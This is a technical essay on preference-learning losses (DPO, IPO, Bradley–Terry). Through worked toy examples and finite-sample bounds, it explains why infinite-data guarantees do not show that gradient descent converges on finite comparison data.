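# Why infinite-data guarantees for preference learning do not show that gradient descent converges on finite data

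## Preference losses and the steps from a theorem to a trained model

Preference learning methods adjust a language model using comparisons between responses. An annotator, usually a person but sometimes another model, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Training then changes the model to favour the kind of response that annotators chose. This happens after pre-training on large amounts of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Comparisons are useful because people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves.

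The usual mathematical justification for such a method is a theorem that assumes unlimited data. It shows that the best policy under some stated objective also minimizes the training loss. Actual training uses a finite set of comparisons and gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters in small steps. The theorem's conclusion may not apply under these conditions.

### From comparisons to a loss

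Preference data are records of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). One of the datasets that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used in *Direct Preference Optimization* contains 170,000 dialogues between a human and an automated assistant, each ending in two responses and a label marking the preferred one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write $p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and they treat the recorded label as a single random draw with that probability. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that a typical pair of responses in real datasets has only one annotation, or at most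 a few.

A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed model from which training starts, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning.

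To connect labels with a policy, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the preference probabilities, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give one motivation for the model from the economics of choice. If a person perceives each reward with independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the higher total, the Bradley–Terry formula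 follows exactly.

The model restricts what preferences can look like. A preference with probability $p$ has log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If A beats B with log-odds 1 (a probability of 0.73) and B beats C with log-odds 1, then A must beat C with log-odds of exactly 2 (a probability of 0.88). Cyclic preferences break this rule. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that preferences with a consistent ordering can break it too, and that a larger network does not help when they do.

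Given the Bradley–Terry assumption, one can estimate the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. In the form of a loss to minimise, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model with this loss and then trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

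$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under $\pi$. It equals zero only when the two distributions agree. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

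Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Suppose that the reference policy gives every response some positive probability, and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

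Putting this expression into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$ and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy for that reward. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, which is fortunate, because computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. What remains is the margin,

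$$m_\theta(x,y_w,y_l) = \beta\,\big[\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big],$$

where $\rho_\theta(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the margin in place of the reward difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta(x,y_w,y_l))\big].$$

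The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the solution over all probability distributions, but the loss is defined only over the policies that the network can express. So $\pi^*$ can minimize the loss only if the network can represent it.

Because training starts at the reference policy, every margin starts at zero. For a single comparison, the gradient of the loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$. A descent step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

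Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, begins from a different objective. It drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and maximises the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response to one from the policy that generated the data, minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$, the counterpart of $\beta$. Write $h_\theta = m_\theta/\beta$ for the change in the log-probability ratio since the reference policy. The loss on comparisons is then a squared error:

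$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\Big(h_\theta(x,y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big].$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the IPO loss gives $h_\theta$ a target of 5 on each comparison. This target is for the change from the reference policy, so a model that fits it perfectly can still rank the rejected response higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this always happens at zero IPO loss if the reference policy's log-probability ratio is below $-1/(2\tau)$. For example, a starting ratio of $-7$ would end at $-2$.

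### Population loss, empirical loss and gradient descent

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ in these formulas hides an ambiguity. It can denote an average over the true distribution of prompts, responses and labels, as if the supply of annotators never ran out, and the result is the population loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. It can also denote an average over the $n$ records in a file, which gives the empirical loss:

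$$\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_n(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(m_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i},y_{l,i})\big).$$

For any fixed policy, the empirical loss converges to the population loss as $n$ grows. Nobody can compute the population loss, so training uses the empirical loss.

A global minimiser of a loss is a parameter setting, or a policy, at which the loss is lowest. A loss may have many global minimisers or none. For example, $e^{-t}$ approaches zero as $t$ increases but never reaches it. A stationary point is a setting at which the gradient is zero. For a smooth loss over unrestricted parameters, every global minimiser is a stationary point, but so are local minima, where the loss is lowest only among nearby settings, and saddle points, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. For a convex loss, one whose graph never curves downwards, every stationary point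 is a global minimiser.

One step of gradient descent is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_n(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta>0$ is the step size. The rule uses the slope at the current setting and nothing else about the loss. Practitioners run more elaborate versions. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately, with batches of 64 comparisons and a step size that rose to one millionth over the first 150 steps. Zeng and colleagues name a relative of it, AdamW, as the default for language models. Plain gradient descent on the full sample is the simplest case, and a guarantee for it does not automatically extend to these variants.

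### An example with two responses

A case with one prompt and two possible responses, A and B, is small enough to solve by hand. The true probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.8, a figure Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also use for illustration. The reference policy gives each response probability 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the DPO paper.

Let $m$ be the margin of A over B. A comparison favours A with probability 0.8 and contributes $-\log\sigma(m)$. Otherwise it favours B and contributes $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The population loss is

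$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -0.8\log\sigma(m) - 0.2\log\sigma(-m),$$

with derivative $\sigma(m)-0.8$. The derivative vanishes when $\sigma(m)=0.8$, that is, at $m=\log 4\approx 1.39$, and since it increases with $m$ this is the only minimiser. The loss there is about 0.50, against 0.69 at the start of training, so even a perfect policy leaves most of the initial loss in place: the annotators really do disagree. Wills and colleagues give the general statement, that the best possible predictor under this loss is the log-odds of the true preference.

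Dividing the reward difference, $\log 4$, by $\beta=0.1$ gives the policy's log-probability ratio, $\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\approx 13.9$, so the odds are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576 to one. One annotator in five prefers B, but the ideal policy would write B less than once in a million attempts. This happens because the KL penalty is small compared with the gain in reward. Moving all probability from the uniform policy onto A raises the expected reward by half of $\log 4$, about 0.69, and adds a penalty of only 0.07. The policy would reproduce the annotators' 80–20 split only at $\beta=1$.

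IPO with $\tau=0.1$ gives a less extreme result. Its population loss is $0.8(h-5)^2 + 0.2(h+5)^2$, where $h$ is the log-probability ratio. The minimum is at $h=3$, which gives A a probability of about 95 per cent.

We can compute a single gradient step for a policy with one free parameter per response, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, where $\pi(A)=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B)$ and both parameters start at zero. The margin is then $0.1(\theta_A-\theta_B)$. The slope of the population loss is $0.1\times(0.5-0.8)=-0.03$ in $\theta_A$ and $+0.03$ in $\theta_B$. A step of size 1 moves the parameters to 0.03 and $-0.03$, so their difference, which is also the log-probability ratio, rises from 0 to 0.06, compared with the 13.9 that minimizes the population loss.

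### Four claims

Between the infinite-data theorem and a trained model lie four separate claims:

1. The ideal policy minimises the population loss.
2. The empirical loss has a minimiser, and this minimiser is near the ideal policy.
3. Gradient descent on the empirical loss approaches that minimiser.
4. It does so in a number of steps that someone can afford to run.

The theorems establish the first claim, under assumptions about the preferences, the network and the data. None of the others follows from it.

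Moving to a finite sample changes the function being minimised. Suppose that the true rate of preferring A to B is 0.8 and that seven of ten annotators choose A, which is unremarkable at that rate. The empirical loss then has its minimiser at $\log(7/3)\approx 0.85$, where the log-probability ratio is 8.5 instead of 13.9. The estimated margin is about 40 per cent too small, but the policy's output is barely affected, since both policies produce A practically every time. A proof that the estimate is close must therefore specify which distance it bounds. It must also exclude or repair samples in which all ten annotators choose A, because the DPO loss then has no minimiser. Such unanimity is ordinary when each pair has one label and, as Fisch and colleagues stress, there are far more parameters than comparisons.

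Gradient descent can fail to reach a minimiser even when the loss has a good one. The DPO loss is convex in the margin, but a network's margins are complicated functions of its parameters, so the loss need not be convex in the parameters. Suppose the log-probability ratio in the example is the product $w_1w_2$ of two weights that both start at zero. The policy then starts at the uniform reference, as it should, and any pair of weights whose product is 13.9 minimises the population loss. But the slope in $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2$ and the slope in $w_2$ is proportional to $w_1$, so both slopes are zero at the start and gradient descent never moves. A small random change to the weights would let it escape this saddle point, so this toy model shows only that convergence is not guaranteed, not that real networks will get stuck. The toy model also has infinitely many minimisers, and once the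 weights do move, the starting point determines which one gradient descent approaches. These minimisers all give the same policy, but on real data, different minimisers may give different policies for prompts and responses outside the sample.

Statistical theory often assumes that training finds a minimiser of the empirical loss. The finite-sample bounds of Wills and colleagues separate the errors due to limited data, a limited network and preferences that violate Bradley–Terry, but they are bounds for such a minimiser. The last step in Zeng and colleagues' outline of DPO is likewise to output the parameters that minimise the empirical loss. When discussing supervised fine-tuning, they acknowledge that exact minimisation is not possible when the class of policies is non-convex, and add that they know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance.

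Convergence concerns only the limit, so proving it does not establish how many steps gradient descent needs. In the two-parameter example with step size 1, the first step is the largest because the slope flattens as the margin grows, and no step adds more than 0.06 to the log-probability ratio. Gradient descent therefore needs more than 231 steps to raise the ratio from zero to 13.9, even with only one prompt and two responses. With step size 200, which is still small enough to guarantee convergence here, the ratio reaches 12 after one step and about 13.3 after two. Both runs converge to the same policy.

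## What the infinite-data theorems prove

The two-response calculation contains most of the proof that the ideal policy minimises the population loss. Take any prompt and any two responses $y$ and $y'$. Let $p$ be the true probability that an annotator prefers $y$, and let $m$ be the model's margin of $y$ over $y'$. With unlimited labels, the pair contributes

$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\sigma(m)\big).$$

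The entropy $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ does not depend on the model. In that calculation, it is the 0.50 of loss that remained even with a perfect policy. The KL term compares a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ to one that lands heads with probability $\sigma(m)$. It is zero when $\sigma(m)=p$ and positive otherwise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the whole population loss is also a constant plus a KL divergence, averaged over pairs weighted by how often they appear in the data.

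If the Bradley–Terry model holds with true reward $r^*$, then $p=\sigma(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y'))$. Any function $f(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+c(x)$ has the correct margin on every pair, because the prompt-only term $c(x)$ cancels, so it minimises the loss. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state the result in this form in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* and credit its parts to earlier work, including the original DPO paper. The probabilities of the corresponding policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{f/\beta}$, must sum to one, so $c(x)=-\beta\log Z(x)$ and the policy is the ideal policy $\pi^*$.

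This argument treats the reward of each response as a variable that can be set independently. The loss is convex in these rewards because $-\log\sigma(m)$ has the positive second derivative $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ and $m$ is a difference of two rewards. The network's parameters $\theta$ appear only in the assumption that some setting of them produces $\pi^*$.

### What every minimiser has in common

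If the KL divergence on a pair is zero, the model predicts the true preference probability for that pair. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that, when the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, every global minimiser does this for almost every pair that appears in the data. The result does not cover other pairs. Suppose annotators compare only A with B and B with C, and prefer A to B and B to C 73 per cent of the time, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example. The fitted reward predicts that they would prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time, but the true figure could be 50 per cent without raising the loss.

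A dataset can also fit the Bradley–Terry model for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgement. Developers sometimes take the preferred responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. If the two draws are independent given the prompt, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with reward

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. For example, let the strong model write A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weak model with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios are 3, 1 and 0.2, so the predicted chance that A beats C is 15/16. A direct count agrees: A wins against C in 30 per cent of records and loses in 2 per cent. If the weak model is also the reference policy, DPO with $\beta=1$ has the strong model as its ideal policy. With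 $\beta=0.1$ the ratios enter to the tenth power, and the ideal policy writes A more than 99.99 per cent of the time, although the strong model writes it only 60 per cent of the time.

### When the minimiser is unique

When some responses never appear in comparisons, the minimiser is not unique. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, a uniform reference policy and data that contain only A and B. With the preference rate of 0.8 and $\tau=0.1$ used earlier, the IPO loss fixes the ratio $\pi(A)/\pi(B)$ at $e^3$, about 20, but does not constrain C. One minimiser gives A 95 per cent and C almost nothing, while another gives A about 1 per cent and C 99 per cent. Similarly, Kim and colleagues prove that one can take a minimiser of the DPO loss, scale down the probabilities of all the sampled responses to a prompt by a common factor, distribute the remaining probability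 among unsampled responses in any way, and still have a minimiser.

The uniqueness theorem for IPO excludes such cases by a condition on supports. The support of a policy, written Supp, is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. Let $\mu$ be the policy that generates the data, with two independent draws for each comparison. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues assume

$$\mathrm{Supp}(\mu)=\mathrm{Supp}(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

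and consider only policies $\pi$ with $\mathrm{Supp}(\pi)=\mathrm{Supp}(\mu)$. Among these, the population IPO loss has exactly one local minimum, which is also the global one. Their proof writes the policy as a softmax, $\pi(y)\propto e^{s(y)}$, with one free score $s(y)$ per response. The loss is then a sum of the squares $\mu(y)\mu(y')(s(y)-s(y'))^2$ plus linear and constant terms. This function curves upwards in every direction except the one that adds the same number to every score, and that change leaves the policy as it was.

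Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write the solution explicitly for sampling with full support, meaning that every response has a positive chance of appearing:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(p^*(y\succ\mu)/\tau\big).$$

Here $p^*(y\succ\mu)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. The result holds without assuming a Bradley–Terry model. In the two-response example, the averages are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, and dividing their difference by 0.1 gives the log-probability ratio of 3.

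Chen and colleagues present an analogous result for DPO, and a short argument shows that the minimising policy exists and is unique. Assume finitely many responses, full-support sampling and preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Each pair then adds a strictly convex function of its own margin to the loss, so two minimisers can differ only by a constant added to all the scores, which leaves the policy unchanged. A minimiser exists because the loss tends to infinity if any margin grows without limit in either direction, since some annotators prefer each response in the pair. This argument does not need the Bradley–Terry model either, although without it the minimiser may fail to match the preferences. If everybody prefers A in the two-response example, the condition on the probabilities fails and the DPO loss has no minimiser, even with unlimited labels. The IPO loss still has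 one, which at $\tau=0.1$ gives A a probability of 99.3 per cent.

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) contains a claim about the path as well as the destination. Its preference loss is

$$-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)^\alpha}{\pi(y_w\mid x)^\alpha+\pi(y_l\mid x)^\alpha}\right],$$

which equals the DPO loss with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=\alpha$, divided by $\alpha$. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, data that cover every pair, and a tabular policy, which has one free parameter for each prompt and response. Under these conditions the loss has a unique minimiser, the softmax of $r/\alpha$, and no other stationary point. The theorem also describes the minimiser as globally absorbing: gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps ends there from any starting point.

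One can check directly that the distance to the optimum shrinks along such a path. Take a single prompt and $\alpha>0$, and let $p_\pi(y\succ y')$ be the preference probability that the current policy implies and $w(y,y')$ the frequency of the pair. While all probabilities are positive,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|\pi-\pi^*\|^2=-\sum_{\{y,y'\}}w(y,y')\,\big[p^*(y\succ y')-p_\pi(y\succ y')\big]\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}-\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi(y')}\right].$$

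Both brackets are positive if the policy underestimates $y$ relative to $y'$, and negative if it overestimates $y$. Each product is therefore at least zero, so the distance falls until the policy equals $\pi^*$. The formula gives no lower limit on how fast the distance falls, and steps of ordinary size could overshoot. The theorem also covers only the preference loss, while the full training method adds a KL penalty that moves the minimiser.

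All the results in the table assume unlimited labels.

| Result | Assumption about preferences | Assumption about comparisons | Assumption about the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal policy minimises the DPO loss (Kim and colleagues) | Bradley–Terry | None, but other minimisers may exist | Can represent $\pi^*$ |
| Every minimiser is correct on compared pairs (Pukdee and colleagues) | Bradley–Terry on those pairs | None | Can represent the true preferences |
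| Unique minimum for IPO (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues) | None | Independent draws from $\mu$, with the same support as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Any policy with that support |
| Unique minimiser for DPO (direct argument) | Probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 | Every pair has a positive chance | Unrestricted |
| No other stationary point (*Soft Preference Optimization*) | Bradley–Terry | Every pair has a positive chance | Tabular |

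### Convexity in margins and convexity in parameters

*Soft Preference Optimization* is explicit that it uses a tabular model to remove the local minima and saddle points that neural networks can create. The chain rule shows where they come from. For a margin $m$ that depends on parameters $\theta$, the matrix of second derivatives of the population DPO loss is

$$\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^{\top}\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(m)-p)\,\nabla^2 m\big].$$

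The first average comes from the convexity of the loss in the margins and never makes the loss curve downwards. The second multiplies the prediction error on each pair by the curvature of the margin, and it can have either sign. It vanishes if the margins are linear in the parameters. They are linear for a tabular policy with free softmax scores, and for a log-linear policy, whose response scores are linear in fixed features, because the normalising constant cancels in the margin. The second average also vanishes when every prediction is correct, so the loss cannot curve downwards at a perfect fit. Between the starting point and a perfect fit, neither condition is guaranteed for a network, so its loss can curve downwards.

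A single parameter is enough to create a false minimum. Return to two responses with a true preference rate of 0.8, and let the margin be

$$m(\theta)=\theta\,(\theta-1.5)^2.$$

At $\theta=0$ the margin is zero, so the policy starts at the reference. The margin can take any value, so the model can represent the ideal policy, at $\theta\approx2.28$, where $m=\log4$. But as $\theta$ increases from zero, the margin rises to 0.5 at $\theta=0.5$, falls back to zero at $\theta=1.5$ and rises from then on. Gradient descent with small steps starts in the right direction but stops at $\theta=0.5$. The predicted preference there is 0.62 instead of 0.8, and the loss is 0.57 instead of 0.50. A small random change to the starting point does not help, because the loss slopes down towards $\theta=0.5$ from both sides. The margin function is artificial, and real networks may not have such local minima, but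 the function satisfies every assumption of the theorem that $\pi^*$ minimises the population loss.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

The Bradley–Terry assumption can fail on its own, with unlimited labels and an unrestricted policy. Wills and colleagues measure the failure with a quantity they call triangle-curl. Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the log-odds that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ for some prompt. The Bradley–Terry rule that log-odds add up then becomes, for any three responses,

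$$f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1)=0,$$

The triangle-curl $\mathcal{I}(f^*)$ is the average square of the left-hand side over three responses drawn independently from the data-generating policy. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, provided the log-odds have a finite mean square. This condition rules out preferences with probability 0 or 1.

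If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, then every log-odds is $\log4\approx1.39$ and the sum around the triangle is 4.16. Under uniform sampling, three draws are all different with probability 2/9, and if any repeat, the sum is zero. The triangle-curl is therefore $\frac29\times4.16^2\approx3.84$.

DPO cannot learn anything from this cycle. Let $s(y)$ be the reward that the policy assigns to $y$. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each $s(y)$ is zero, which gives

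$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)=p^*(y\succ\mu).$$

The model's average predicted win rate for each response must equal the true average. In the cycle, all three averages are one half, so all three rewards are equal and the ideal policy is the reference policy for every $\beta$. The loss on each pair of different responses stays at 0.69, although a predictor free to give each pair its own log-odds could reach 0.50. Averaged over all draws, a third of which pair a response with itself, the excess loss is 0.128. This lies between the general bounds of Wills and colleagues. Their upper bound for an unrestricted reward is $\mathcal{I}(f^*)/24$, or 0.160 here. If every true and predicted probability lies strictly between some $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, their lower bound is $\delta^2\mathcal{I}(f^*)/6$, or about 0.026 here for $\delta$ just below 0.2.

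Milder violations cause a different problem, in which the response that wins every contest is not the one that training favors most. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, while B beats C with probability 0.95. These preferences are not cyclic, and A wins every contest. But under uniform sampling the average win rate, counting a draw against itself as one half, is 0.53 for A and 0.63 for B. The left-hand side of the equation above increases with $s(y)$, so DPO raises B more than A. IPO does the same, since its solution depends directly on $p^*(y\succ\mu)$. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a uniform reference policy, no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank such an overall winner first for every possible set of preferences.

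They also show that IPO keeps the annotators' order under any full-support sampling if preferences are strongly transitive, a weaker condition than Bradley–Terry. Preferences are strongly transitive if, whenever the order is $i$, $j$, $k$, the probability that $i$ beats $k$ is at least as large as both the probability that $i$ beats $j$ and the probability that $j$ beats $k$. The example's preferences are not strongly transitive, because A is less likely to beat C than B is. Preferences of 0.8 on all three pairs are strongly transitive, although their log-odds miss the sum that Bradley–Terry requires by 1.39. Under independent sampling, DPO and IPO raise responses in the same order, so the guarantee also holds for DPO's minimiser when one exists.

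Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that, with infinite data, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy even without the Bradley–Terry assumption, as long as the reward-model loss has a minimiser and RLHF uses that minimiser as its reward. How well this policy matches the annotators' preferences depends on how far those preferences are from any that a reward model can represent and, unlike in the Bradley–Terry case, on which pairs the data contain.

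### Policies that cannot express the reward

The opposite failure occurs when a true reward exists but the policy class is too small to represent it. Wills and colleagues distinguish this problem from their own subject. They describe *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2026) as showing how restrictions on the policy class can keep DPO's induced rewards from matching the reward that generated the preferences.

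A log-linear policy with one parameter shows how much harm this can do. Let A be a short answer, B a medium one and C a long one, with true rewards 0, 1 and $-1$. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy can only tilt its output towards longer or shorter answers:

$$\pi_\theta(A):\pi_\theta(B):\pi_\theta(C)=1:e^{\theta}:e^{2\theta}.$$

No value of $\theta$ makes the medium answer the most likely. Suppose the data-generating policy writes the short and medium answers 45 per cent of the time each and the long answer 10 per cent of the time, and let $\beta=0.1$. Most comparisons between different answers are then between short and medium, and the medium answer wins 73 per cent of these. The population DPO loss is convex in $\theta$ and has its unique minimum at $\theta\approx0.83$. The resulting policy writes the long answer, the worst of the three, 61 per cent of the time. Its expected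 reward is about $-0.35$, compared with zero for the reference policy.

All the other assumptions hold in this example: the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, every pair appears in the data and the supply of labels is unlimited. The optimisation problem is also easy, yet the minimiser is worse than the starting point. Maximising the KL-penalised reward directly over the same one-parameter family gives $\theta\approx-0.84$, which favours short answers and has an expected reward of about 0.15. DPO and the RLHF objective share an optimum only when the policy class contains it. Otherwise, DPO finds the policy that best fits the preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, and that policy need not have a high expected reward.

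A larger network can remove this source of error. Wills and colleagues bound the best achievable excess loss for ReLU networks, a standard type built from functions that are zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones. Their bound has the form

$$C\left(\frac{1}{L_0^2N_0^2}\right)^{2\kappa/d}+\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}(f^*),$$

where $L_0$ and $N_0$ control the depth and width of the network, $d$ is the dimension of its input and $\kappa\le1$ measures the smoothness of the reward that best approximates the preferences. The first term goes to zero as the network grows, though slowly in high dimensions. With $d=100$ and $\kappa=1$, doubling the width reduces it by less than 3 per cent. The triangle-curl term stays the same at every size.

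### A finite-sample bound for an exact minimiser

Wills and colleagues extend this bound to $n$ independent comparisons. They clip the rewards to lie between $-B$ and $B$, so that no single comparison can have an unlimited loss, and they assume that an exact minimiser of the empirical loss exists. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, its excess population loss is no more than the bound above plus

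$$8\,\mathfrak{R}_n+2\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how closely the network's rewards can follow random plus and minus signs on a sample of size $n$. For $B=2$, $\alpha=0.05$ and 170,000 comparisons, the last term is only about 0.026. But a network large enough to fit any pattern of signs has $\mathfrak{R}_n=B=2$, which makes the first term 16. The clipped loss cannot exceed about 4.02, so in that case the bound holds but adds no information. A larger network reduces the approximation error but can increase $\mathfrak{R}_n$, and the theorem does not specify a size that balances the two.

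The bound allows for imperfect training by adding $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the gap between the empirical loss that training reaches and the lowest possible empirical loss. Wills and colleagues do not bound this gap, and no property of the data alone could bound it. In the example with $m(\theta)=\theta(\theta-1.5)^2$, a sample in which exactly 80 per cent of annotators choose A has the same loss curve as the population. On such a sample, gradient descent with small steps from the reference policy leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ at about 0.07, regardless of the number of comparisons or the length of training.

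## When the finite-sample loss has no minimiser

The bound of Wills and colleagues assumes that the empirical loss has an exact minimiser, but the DPO loss often has none. Each record adds $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss, where the margin $m$ is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's. This term keeps falling as $m$ grows, approaching zero without reaching it. A sample is separable if some direction in parameter space raises every margin, which can happen even with a single label. Moving further in that direction always lowers the loss, so no finite parameter setting minimises it.

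### Gradient descent on one label

Return to the example with two responses, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, and suppose that the file contains one record, in which the annotator chose A. With the same free parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ as before, the slope of the loss is $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ in $\theta_A$ and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ in $\theta_B$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore moves the two parameters apart by $2\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, and the margin changes by

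$$m_{t+1}-m_t=2\eta\beta^2\,\sigma(-m_t).$$

With $\eta=1$ the first step adds 0.01. Later steps add less, but always something. Because the steps are so small, one can treat $t$ as continuous time, which gives $(1+e^m)\,dm=2\eta\beta^2\,dt$ and, after integration from zero,

$$m_t+e^{m_t}-1\approx 2\eta\beta^2\,t.$$

The table follows this path and adds the population loss for a true preference rate of 0.8, which gradient descent does not see.

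| Step | Margin | Log-probability ratio of A to B | Empirical loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 220 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 29.0 | 0.054 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 5.28 | 52.8 | 0.0051 | 1.06 |
| 100,000 | 7.60 | 76.0 | 0.0005 | 1.52 |

The margin passes the correct value of 1.39 near step 220 and keeps growing. The empirical loss cannot show where that point is, because a single vote for A is the likely result whether 80 or 99 per cent of annotators prefer A. The population loss rises from then on. By about step 1,450 it is higher than it was for the untrained reference policy, although the empirical loss has fallen at every step.

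For large $t$ the formula gives a margin of about $\log(t/50)$ and an empirical loss of about $50/t$. The loss and its slope both converge to zero. The margin does not converge, because step $t$ adds roughly $1/t$ to it and the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ grows without limit. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 to the margin. The policy's probability of A tends to one and its probability of B to zero, but no finite $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ produce this limiting policy. A claim that gradient descent "converges" on such data can therefore be true of the loss and the output probabilities but false of the parameters.

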